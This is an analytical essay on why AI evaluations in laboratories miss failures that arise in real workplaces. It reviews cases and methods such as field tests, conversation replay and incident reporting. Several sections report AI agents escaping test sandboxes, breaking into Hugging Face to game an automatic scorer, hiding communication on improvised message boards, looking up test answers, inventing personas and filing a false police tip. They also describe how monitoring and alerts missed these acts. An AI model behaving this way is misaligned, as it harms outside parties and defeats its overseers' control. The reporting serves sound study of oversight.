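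OpenAI wrote this account within about a week of restoring the old version and calls its explanation an early assessment. The company believes the problem came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behavior block a release even when the metrics look good. It also said it had not fully recognized how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it could learn by studying its own users.

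### Agents that left their test environments

AI agents can take actions as well as give answers, so they may do more damage when they fail. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes several incidents from August 2026. Meta said that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and broken into another company's systems. On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had invented online identities to try to persuade a developer to approve malicious code. A few days later, it emerged that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had used an unintended internet connection to look up the answers to a test on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The intrusion at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed in July, also began in a test.

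In each case, evaluators were testing an agent under conditions they had set, and it acted outside the limits they intended. They had usually placed the agent in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from the internet and other systems. In several incidents, the sandbox had an opening they didn't know about, such as one left by a configuration error. Like a company's network, a sandbox is a particular site with its own flaws, and its builders can be wrong about how it works.

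These incidents are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary company work. Several of the tests called for hacking skills, which a company would not normally request from an agent that handles purchases or customer records. An agent can also cause trouble without trying to break in. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at Starkey Hearing, told TechTarget that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. Venkata described a scenario, without saying that it had happened, in which an agent restarts a service to repair it. Whether a restart is safe could depend on what else at the company relies on that service, which the company's engineers are much more likely to know than the agent's developer.

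Publicly known incidents are likely to overrepresent dramatic escapes and underrepresent mundane local mistakes. A company has little reason to disclose that its agent skipped an approval or damaged a database, but an evaluator can hardly hide that its agent broke into someone else's systems.

### How the cases fit the three claims

The three claims about laboratories concern where failures arise, who can recognize them and whether tests systematically miss them. The next table shows where each failure could occur and what a laboratory would have needed to find it.

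| Failure | Where it could occur | Who recognized it | What a laboratory needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sepsis model's low accuracy | Many hospitals, to different degrees | Researchers using patient records | A clinical definition of sepsis |
| Wrong alert threshold for the revised model | Any hospital that copies another's threshold | Researchers comparing hospitals | Each hospital's records |
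| Rejected eye images | Clinics with poor images or older patients | Nurses, patients and visiting researchers | A count of rejections and knowledge of what a referral costs |
| Poor medical advice to the public | Wherever people describe symptoms to a chatbot | Researchers running an experiment | Ordinary people as test users |
| Errors by warm models | Wherever someone makes a model warmer | Researchers running an experiment | Different test questions |
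| GPT-4o's flattery | Among ChatGPT's users generally | Testers in part, then OpenAI through user feedback | A test for sycophancy |
| Agents leaving sandboxes | Wherever the environment has an opening | Evaluators and developers, in the reported cases | A check of the environment for openings |

None of these failures depended on a combination of systems and habits found at only one organization. The alert threshold comes closest, because the right number differs by hospital and Epic can't work it out without local data. But each hospital can calculate the number from its own records using the same method, so it isn't tacit knowledge.

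The Thai clinics are the best example of a failure that insiders were better placed to recognize. Nurses knew that a rejected image meant a lost day's work, and they could have explained this to anyone who asked. Someone in a laboratory could have counted the rejected images, and the earlier test must have had some way to identify them, since it used only gradable ones. But the count alone would not have shown the lost work. The slow internet connections were an ordinary technical problem that a visit or a phone call before installation would probably have revealed.

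The claim that a better laboratory test would have caught a failure is easy to make afterward, so it should be judged by whether the developers could have known enough to run that test beforehand. The developers of the first sepsis model could have, because researchers already knew that billing codes were unreliable. OpenAI could also have known to test the GPT-4o update for sycophancy, because its own staff had been discussing the problem. Researchers found the problems with the warm models and in the chatbot study through experiments that a developer could have run.

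The openings in the sandboxes were access errors, and closing them would have prevented some of the escapes. But it would also have hidden that Kimi K3 would look up the answers if it could. A company that deploys such an agent needs to know this, because its own systems will have openings too.

The sepsis model and the GPT-4o update most clearly support the idea that tests miss failures systematically. Epic judged its model partly by when clinicians acted, but the model used clinicians' antibiotic orders as an input. OpenAI judged its update partly by the same kind of user ratings it had used in training. In both cases, a larger test of the same kind would have had the same weakness. However, the cause was a poor choice of measure, and local knowledge was only one way to discover it.

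These cases can't show how often failures depend on a single organization. Most became public because researchers published a study, and a study of software used by hundreds of hospitals or a chatbot used by millions of people is more useful to its readers than a study of one company's approval form. Failures that only a few employees could recognize would be among the least likely to appear here, even if such failures were common.

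## Who noticed the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Both companies published what they had noticed and when, which is rare for an AI failure.

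The next table combines the technical report that OpenAI published in August with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Who noticed | What they saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team at OpenAI | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | Not given |
| June 27 | OpenAI's responders | An alert about a port sweep | Traced it to an evaluation and advised that it didn't have to stop |
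| July 5 | OpenAI's responders | An alert after a shared software service failed | Repaired the service; evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| By July 16 | Hugging Face | Related signals in its own monitoring data | Removed the intruder and announced the intrusion |
| July 19 | OpenAI's responders | An alert about unusual activity by internal accounts | Investigated and stopped the evaluation |
| July 20 | Both companies | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | Connected the two |

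The intrusion ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face noticed it within five days of its start. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its models were responsible, 55 days after its staff first saw agents behaving oddly. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

### An alert with an accurate explanation

A port sweep is a type of port scan, like the one the vulnerability scanner ran in the European SOC. OpenAI's responders asked where the traffic came from and were correctly told that it was from a cybersecurity evaluation, where attack-like behavior is expected.

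The alert therefore looked like one set off by harmless activity. But the European company had authorized its scanner to probe other machines, whereas OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated. Someone told that the traffic came from an evaluation would know who was responsible for it, but not why the agents were outside their limits.

The responders had looked beyond the name of the evaluation and found that agents were leaving messages for one another in a service that OpenAI provided for installing software. They apparently had the most important facts in June and judged them tolerable.

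Judging the responders harshly may be unfair. OpenAI doesn't report how many alerts its cybersecurity evaluations normally set off or how many of those prove harmless. If nearly all are harmless, stopping the run for each alert would make the evaluations hard to finish. June 27 was also a Saturday, so the responders may have had fewer colleagues to consult, although OpenAI doesn't give this as a reason.

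After the outage on July 4, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the shared service. They took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and reported the weakness to the software's developer. All the repairs OpenAI describes were to the service, so the responders seem to have treated the episode as a software fault rather than as evidence of what the models would do if they found another one. On July 8, a day after evaluations resumed, agents found a new way to exchange messages.

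One team had seen the message board in May and responders had found it in June, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about it or understand its significance. The information seems not to have reached the people who could have acted on it, whereas Target's main security operations center had at least received its subsidiary's warning.

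The sighting in May was perhaps the more important missed chance. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July used a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board and unintended internet access were available. Acting in May might have kept that experience out of the model's training, but nobody has tested whether the model would then have behaved differently.

OpenAI's most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. How well this works could depend on the definition of a false positive, which is disputed. The June alert correctly reported a port sweep, so it was genuine under the narrow definition, and a similar alert would lead to a pause. The broader definition also counts alerts with benign triggers as false positives, so staff could close a similar alert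 within minutes because an evaluation triggered it.

OpenAI also has AI systems that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. It says the current version of this monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the intrusion. That is plausible, because the agents were often explicit about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its searches after it knew what to look for, and it doesn't say how many false alarms the new monitoring raises. If there are many, responders will again be tempted to accept the first reasonable explanation.

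### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security data, and it detected the intrusion from a combination of signals. Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face's staff had an easier question to answer than OpenAI's because nobody had permission to attack Hugging Face's production systems. Once they had confirmed an attack, they didn't have to ask whether it was part of somebody's work. The disclosure attributes the detection to the correlated signals and doesn't describe what any analyst knew about the company, so it is better evidence for good monitoring than for tacit knowledge.

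The intrusion took place over a weekend. Hugging Face later improved its alerting so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that staff may not have seen a warning right away.

Hugging Face correctly recognized that AI agents had carried out the intrusion and that they appeared to be built on a tool for security research. It didn't know which model they used. It considered a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download. Both guesses were reasonable but wrong, because OpenAI had reduced its own models' safeguards for a test. Hugging Face reported the matter to law enforcement. It could reconstruct what the agents had done on its machines, but OpenAI had the records that explained why the intrusion happened.

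While investigating, Hugging Face also encountered a different kind of AI failure. It first gave the attack records to leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers instead.

As with the port scan, the difficulty is that identical text can be part of an attack or the response to one. Local staff knew which it was, but the safeguards could not reliably check. Willison (2026) argues in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that such restrictions may make people less safe by hindering defenders. Removing them would also help attackers, and an attacker could easily claim to be a responder. A laboratory could find this problem without knowing anything about Hugging Face by asking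 any incident responder for a typical request.

### How the companies matched their records

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17, the day after the announcement, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Evidently it still considered itself a possible victim.

The July 19 alert came from later agent activity inside OpenAI's network that had played no part in the intrusion, and it had no apparent connection to Hugging Face. On July 20, responders investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account where agents had stored files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. It also reported that its investigation had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

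Hugging Face's evidence pointed toward OpenAI, but an outside attacker might have taken over an OpenAI server. OpenAI had the credentials but needed Hugging Face to confirm that they were the stolen ones. The sites that studied the WANK worm separately in 1989 had a similar problem.

OpenAI's discovery also depended partly on luck. If the later activity hadn't set off an alert, the company might have continued to attribute the intrusion to someone else. It might also have found the credentials and called Hugging Face without the public announcement, so it is hard to say how much the announcement contributed.

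Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret." The matching of records supports this. Delangue also called for every defender to have broad access to AI, which would suit a company that distributes open models. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 lends some support to this, but one investigation can't settle whether wider access would help defenders more than attackers.

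### What outside reviewers added

OpenAI invited researchers from Redwood Research and METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, to examine the agents' behavior. The researchers worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

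In July, OpenAI said the models were trying to steal the test's solutions. The reviewers reached a different explanation after studying about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. They found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept those answers.

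The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, but as the reviewers understood it, OpenAI had never built that check. The reviewers could see from the transcripts what the agents expected. To tell that the expectation was false, they also needed to know how OpenAI had set up the scorer.

The reviewers also needed local help with smaller points. Many messages contained the word "PHASEONE", which they took to be a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. An outsider with only the message log could have built a mistaken timeline around it.

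METR describes the review's limits in some detail. The records were so long that the reviewers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove confidential information, although the reviewers say that, apart from removals they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They say they stand by their conclusions but made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting reviewers.

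The review didn't cover OpenAI's investigation, and the reviewers didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report. They focused on what agents did from July 7 onward, so the published explanation of the June 27 advice is still OpenAI's. It is a few sentences long and doesn't give the responders' reasons. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. Without them, readers can't judge whether different wording might have made the limits clearer.

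### A failure that began in a laboratory

In one respect, the incident is weak evidence that laboratories miss what happens in workplaces, because the failure arose in a laboratory, under conditions that few customers would create. OpenAI had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products do, and it hadn't applied the safeguards that would normally flag such tasks.

Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 (22 percent) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An internal OpenAI model carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent, and it rarely gave up.

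After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often models compromise systems outside their task. In its preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. A second model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tested.

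These results suggest that a customer would have been much less likely to encounter the failure. But they come from OpenAI, whose products they favor, and readers can't tell from a 100-fold reduction alone how often agents still misbehave. If agents misbehaved in 10 percent of runs without the production setup, they would misbehave in one run in 1,000 with it. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so at that rate dozens would still misbehave. Ordinary customers' tasks should carry less risk because they rarely call for hacking, but OpenAI measured the reduction on ExploitGym, not on those tasks.

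OpenAI describes the incident as the result of a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Of the AI cases, it comes closest to a failure that depended on one workplace, in this case a laboratory. But some of the problem lay in the model and would have been present at another site too. When OpenAI reviewed the model's training records, it found that cheating and attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding systems had both become more common as training went on.

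The failure occurred during OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluation, which was not designed to detect it. No ExploitGym score would have shown that agents had broken into another company. OpenAI learned of the break-in from security alerts and from Hugging Face. It could then investigate in ways Hugging Face could not, such as by searching millions of past runs and repeating the evaluation with different safeguards.

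### A false police tip and a missed set of transcripts

On October 9, Anthropic reported several less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), including Claude models submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions on data. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact."

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip. It falsely claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases or submitting anything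 destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions."

The tip went unnoticed for 72 days. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28. The company told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable."

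The Philadelphia police and Anthropic both had a record of the tip from the day Claude sent it. The police system had marked it as spam, so nobody passed it to investigators. This prevented harm, but it also left the police with no reason to ask who had sent it. Even a detective who read it might have seen only another worthless anonymous tip. Anthropic's log showed that an AI model had made the tip up, and someone reading the log could have seen the problem without knowing anything about Philadelphia or its police.

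Anthropic overlooked one break-in in its own records until it prepared to share transcripts with an outside organization, METR. After searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, the company had reported on July 30 that Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems in three incidents. In August, while gathering the transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from about seven months earlier, in January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

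Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic published that result on September 9, almost three weeks before it found the police tip. A search for serious break-ins could easily miss a submitted tip form, because anyone is allowed to fill one in.

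Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these." This protects the owners of real websites, but it also means Anthropic is testing its agents without the live web that many of its customers' agents use.

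## Ways to bring local knowledge into AI evaluation

Evaluators can make tests more realistic without giving agents access to the live web. They can ask an organization's staff how they work, recruit members of the public as testers, or replay records of past use. The organization can also test a system before relying on it, let researchers work alongside its staff, or report problems that appear later. Only some of these methods have produced measured results.

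### Written descriptions of a workplace

Context specification turns what people at an organization want or fear from an AI system into something an evaluator can measure. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes the steps. Evaluators gather organization charts, policies, logs and process maps. They also interview or survey the people who will choose the system, use it or be affected by its decisions. They group the answers under defined headings such as "over-reliance", then work out how the system might lead to each outcome and what evidence would reveal it. They record the results in a Context Brief, which also separates the questions they could answer with a computer test from those that require watching people work.

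Their example is a publicly owned railway that wants software to rank applicants for jobs as rail operations controllers. The brief notes that recruiters are short of time and have begun to trust the top-ranked applicants, and that the ranking may neglect the skills a controller needs when trains are disrupted. It also lists open questions, such as how often recruiters overrule the software and whether anyone records it. A laboratory with this brief could test how the software ranks applicants who have those skills, but it would have to observe recruiters under time pressure to measure whether they rely on the ranking too much. Because the railway is hypothetical, the example can't show whether a brief would uncover a failure that ordinary tests miss.

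Holmes and colleagues expect language models to help by summarizing policies and logs, but say that evaluators usually learn about unwritten workarounds and incentives only through direct contact with staff. They also warn that an organization's documents are often incomplete or out of date, and that office politics may limit what people will say or agree to record. Even when staff are willing to talk, asking them may not be enough. The university analysts mentioned the tunnels on their network only after the AI assistant got stuck on them, so evaluators would probably learn more if they let staff try the system first and then asked what it got wrong.

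Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, started from real uses of AI. They met 17 experts from US financial services, including staff from some of the country's largest financial institutions. They sent the experts a worksheet in advance with questions about a use of AI, its users, intended outcomes, likely benefits and harms, and how to measure success. In meetings of about an hour, the experts described six uses, such as drafting credit memos and reports of suspicious transactions. The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4 expand these into 107 detailed scenarios in three rounds, and checked its output after each round.

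The experts supplied six uses, and a language model supplied most of the detail in the 107 scenarios. That detail may be realistic for a bank in general, but it can't include one bank's unusual approval step unless an expert mentioned it. The researchers asked only for non-proprietary uses. All the uses were internal, and several, such as helping programmers, could have come from any industry. Choong and colleagues wrote a rubric for judging whether a scenario is ready to use but have not formally tested it with experts. They prepared the scenarios for future evaluations, so there are no results yet on how AI systems handle them.

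Other evaluators use an invented workplace. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a test that places harmful requests in a simulated deployment, where a language model has written the documents and the conversation history. The test is cheap and easy to repeat, but nothing in those documents comes from a real organization.

Written descriptions of local conditions mainly help to test whether some failures arise only in particular organizations, because a laboratory can often reproduce a condition once someone has described it. If the descriptions also explain what should count as a failure in that organization, they help with failures that only insiders recognize.

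### Field tests with recruited users

In the pilot of its ARIA program, NIST tested the same AI applications with scripts and with people. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organizations submitted seven applications. Each application had to plan meals, plan travel, or discuss a television series without giving away the plot. These tasks stood in for more serious ones. Keeping a plot secret, for example, represented protecting private or dangerous information.

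The pilot tested applications in three ways. In model testing, an engineer typically ran a short script of requests (eight for the meal planner). In red teaming, testers tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people chatted with the application until they felt they had what they needed, then filled in a questionnaire. Annotators also read the conversations and marked problems such as outdated information.

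*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how the researchers combined these judgments into a score from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. It gives results for three applications, based on 196 annotated sessions and the opinions of 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. The scripted and field scores are hard to compare directly because the field score includes users' opinions and some extra annotation questions. The last column below shows the field score recalculated from figures published by NIST (2025), using only the five annotation questions shared with the scripted test.

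| Application | Scripted test | Field test, as published | Field test, same five questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.36 | 2.13 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 4.29 | 2.88 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 2.80 | 2.84 |

The travel planner looked riskier with field testers than with the script, but the meal planner looked much less risky. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems with the meal planner, that its model may handle isolated prompts badly, or that the script may not have resembled real requests. Inattentive users can't fully explain the difference, since annotators also gave the field conversations much lower scores. Parts of the script do seem odd, such as a request for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better."

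The samples were small, and Greenberg and colleagues warn against ranking models by these scores because they had not yet calculated the uncertainty. Still, the results complicate the claim that laboratories systematically miss failures, because a scripted test can also make a system look worse than it is in use. Annotators also had trouble recognizing failures. In 111 of the 741 judgments in one set of annotations (15 percent), they couldn't tell whether an application had broken its rules.

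ARIA's field testers used the applications in what a NIST planning document calls "pseudo-real world conditions," not in their own jobs. Such tests can reveal problems with the way ordinary people phrase requests, as the Oxford study of medical chatbots did, but they won't reveal one company's approval step. GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that future rounds will let agencies and industries adapt the scores to the risks they are willing to accept. This would make a score more useful to each of them but harder to compare with anyone else's.

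Schwartz and Waters plan field tests with thousands of people through their group, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME). Panelists working remotely would carry out realistic tasks and report where they corrected the system, ignored it or gave up. Automated chatbot sessions would cover the same tasks for comparison. A "metrics hub" would publish measures such as how much rework the system caused. Organizations would sponsor tests in conditions similar to their own without exposing proprietary data. This arrangement lowers the cost for each organization and protects privacy, but it also leaves out many of the details that make an organization unusual.

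In *CIRCLE*, Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027) propose a six-stage cycle that starts with a context brief, moves through field trials and analysis, and ends with monitoring of the system in use. They want every site to define problems such as over-reliance in the same way so that evaluators can compare results. They illustrate the cycle with an imagined classroom chatbot and acknowledge that it is slower and more expensive than automated tests. CIRCLE and FRAME are both plans and do not report findings. Reva Schwartz is an author of both proposals and of the paper on context specification, so their agreement is not independent support.

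### Replaying real conversations

Developers can also build tests from records of how people have used their models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. They take a real conversation with an earlier model, delete everything after one of the user's messages, and have a new model write the next reply. An automatic grader checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about a tool. If 12 of 100,000 replies misbehave in a certain way, the predicted rate is 12 in 100,000. Once the model is in use, the researchers apply the same grader to real conversations and calculate:

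error factor = the larger of (predicted rate ÷ actual rate) and (actual rate ÷ predicted rate)

A perfect prediction has an error factor of 1. The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, after automatically removing identifying information.

| Question | Replayed conversations | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Did the test predict whether a misbehavior would become more or less common? | Yes, in 12 of 13 cases with a large change | 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts |
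| Which prediction was closer to GPT-5.4's actual rates? | Replay, for 11 of 20 misbehaviors | The previous model's rate, for the other 9 |
| How often did a detector take the conversation for a test? | 5.1% | 5.4% for real use, at least 98.9% for ordinary tests |

The result in the second row is weaker than the others. Overall, replaying conversations did no better than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. It had a clear advantage only for misbehaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where its estimate was closer in 8 of 11 cases. The GPT-5.4 results were also not quite forecasts, because the researchers updated their method after the model's release, though before they looked at the actual rates.

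The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000 replies, but there were 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test setup and the live product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

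Replaying real conversations addresses the claim that laboratories systematically miss certain failures, because evaluators no longer have to imagine what users will ask. It is much less useful for finding failures specific to one organization. The main study excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and the API, through which companies build OpenAI's models into their own software. A company's forms and procedures are most likely to appear in those places. The study also used only conversations from users who allowed OpenAI to improve its models with their data. Even with the company's records, an automatic grader couldn't spot a skipped approval unless someone had described the approval rule to it.

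Williams and colleagues ran another experiment that was closer to a real workplace, using about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to agents. An agent's work depends on files and services that change over time, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test was meant to predict. The researchers therefore had a second model imitate the responses of OpenAI's systems. They then showed a third model a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first it chose the simulated session only 11.6 percent of the time. That rose to 49.5 percent, about the same as guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only versions of network services.

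Most of that material was OpenAI's own, so realism here depended heavily on written site-specific knowledge. Another company that had kept similar records could in principle replay its own agents' past tasks with a new model. Some of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview could also include copies of its internal code and begin from real user sessions, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary. The evaluators chose some sessions because they had previously led to worrying behavior. This is a good way to find failures but not to estimate how common they are.

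Outside evaluators usually can't get private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. By replaying about 100,000 of them, they predicted misbehavior rates for three recent OpenAI models to within a factor of about three on average. But the errors were about 37 times as large for the six misbehaviors most closely connected with agents as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats and has little of the long, multi-step work in which a company's procedures would matter most.

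### Tests by the organization that will use the system

In local validation, an organization tests a system on its own cases before relying on it. A hospital might run a sepsis model on the records of past patients whose outcomes it knows. It could also run the model on current patients for a few months, recording the scores without showing them to staff. The hospital then learns how often the model is right about its own patients and where to set the alert threshold. Thresholds differed widely among the four health systems that used Epic's revised model.

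A single organization may have too few cases to measure a model's performance precisely. Suppose a hospital has 60 past sepsis cases and the model catches 36 of them, or 60 percent. Allowing for chance, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 48 to 72 percent. With 600 cases and the same detection rate, the range would narrow to 56 to 64 percent.

Rare failures are harder to rule out. If an agent completes n tasks without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because at any higher rate there would have been at least a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. A company that tests its approval step 50 times without a failure can therefore be fairly confident that the agent fails less than 6 percent of the time, but it can't rule out a rate of 5 percent.

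Because local staff decide which answers are right, local validation can find failures that occur only at their organization and failures that only they would recognize. But their mistakes also become part of the test. For example, a security team used to the load balancer's strange traffic might mark an AI assistant wrong for questioning it.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that teams without good evaluations can end up catching problems only after release, when fixing one failure causes others. An organization that saves its test cases can rerun them whenever the developer updates the model. But many organizations have no staff who can design such tests, as Holmes and colleagues point out, and have to rely on general tools that seldom answer their most important questions.

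Results are also hard to compare across organizations when each chooses its own cases and scoring rules. Choong and colleagues suggest sharing general methods and scenarios while keeping sensitive data and results private. A developer could then learn that many customers worry about agents skipping approvals, and test for this, without knowing how often any one customer's agent had done so.

### Researchers inside the organization

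Outside researchers can join an organization's staff, as the students in security operations centers (SOCs) did, and may notice failures that nobody would think to report or test for. Fieldwork is therefore especially useful for testing the claim that only insiders recognize some failures.

Schwartz and Waters describe a study that observed people using generative AI at work. The employees juggled several AI tasks at once and took on a wider range of duties, and their work became more intense and fragmented. Managers who knew only what the models could do might have expected employees to save time. Whether the change in their work counts as an AI failure depends on whether it harmed anyone, but an evaluator could not have discovered it from the models' answers alone.

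Fieldwork like the university study takes months at each site, so few AI developers could do it for many customers. The organization being studied can also refuse permission to publish the most useful details, and researchers who help build a system have an interest in its success. None of these studies counted the failures that fieldworkers found and laboratory testers missed. One team could test a system in a laboratory while another studied it where people used it, and the two could compare the failures they found.

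### Reporting failures after release

Any organization that uses a system can report failures, including organizations that no evaluator has visited. A useful report describes what the system did, what it should have done, and the local conditions that mattered. With that information, a developer can try to reproduce the failure and add it to the tests for later models.

It is hard to judge how safe a system is from the number of reports about it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using self-driving cars. Companies testing these cars in California had to report their mileage and each disengagement, meaning each time a car stopped driving itself. The companies chose different vehicles, routes and conditions, so a low disengagement rate might only have meant easy roads. Companies must also report certain crashes to the US road safety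 agency. Those reports can be incomplete, several may describe the same crash, and they don't include how far the cars had driven.

The crash reports don't include the number of opportunities for something to go wrong, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Suppose one company reports 10 failures by its AI agent in 5,000 tasks, and another reports 20 in 100,000. The second company reports twice as many failures, but its reported failure rate is 0.02 percent, a tenth of the first company's 0.2 percent. If the first company's staff notice every failure and the second company's notice only one in ten, both agents actually fail 0.2 percent of the time.

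Lin and colleagues cite a study that compared the crash rate over 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo rides with benchmarks for human drivers. The study depended on mileage records from Waymo, which had an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues call this a tension between access and independence. The same tension arose in the review of the July 2026 incident, when OpenAI chose the period that outside researchers could examine. Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", in which anyone comparing systems specifies what they are measuring, the number of opportunities for failure, the conditions of use, how failures were recorded and who controlled the data. They have not yet tried it out.

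Many organizations would rather not report failures. Choong and colleagues note that the most compelling examples of AI performing worse at work than in tests are often hard to cite because people describe them at industry events but never publish them.

The law can require some reports. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organizations that use "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to monitor these systems and inform the provider and the authorities of serious incidents. Providers must also report serious incidents to national authorities, and developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report them to the EU's AI Office. The Act's duties take effect at different times, so an organization has to check which ones already apply to its role and system.

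These duties cover only part of what evaluators would want to know. Under the Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. An agent skipping a purchase approval would probably not qualify. Organizations also can't report failures that nobody there recognized.

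People outside the developer and the adopting organization can also report flaws, just as strangers have warned security teams about malicious traffic. They may spot a pattern across several organizations but usually lack the records to explain it. Developers can make these reports more useful by providing a place to send them and assigning staff to match them with the company's own logs.

### Choosing and combining methods

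| Method | Claim it can best address | Measured result so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written descriptions and scenarios | Some failures arise only in particular organizations | None from tests of an AI system | Omits whatever nobody mentions |
| Field tests with recruited users | Laboratories miss failures in a pattern | Scripted scores were both higher and lower than field scores | Testers are not in their own workplace |
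| Replayed conversations | Laboratories miss failures in a pattern | Correct direction in 12 of 13 large changes | Excludes most business use |
| Local validation | Some failures arise only in particular organizations, or only insiders recognize them | Alert thresholds from 14 to 37 at four health systems | Few cases, and staff may be wrong |
| Researchers inside the organization | Only insiders recognize some failures | No comparison with laboratory tests | Months of work at each site |
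| Incident and flaw reports | All three, if someone recognizes the failure and reports it | Counts, but seldom comparable rates | Unknown number of opportunities and missed failures |

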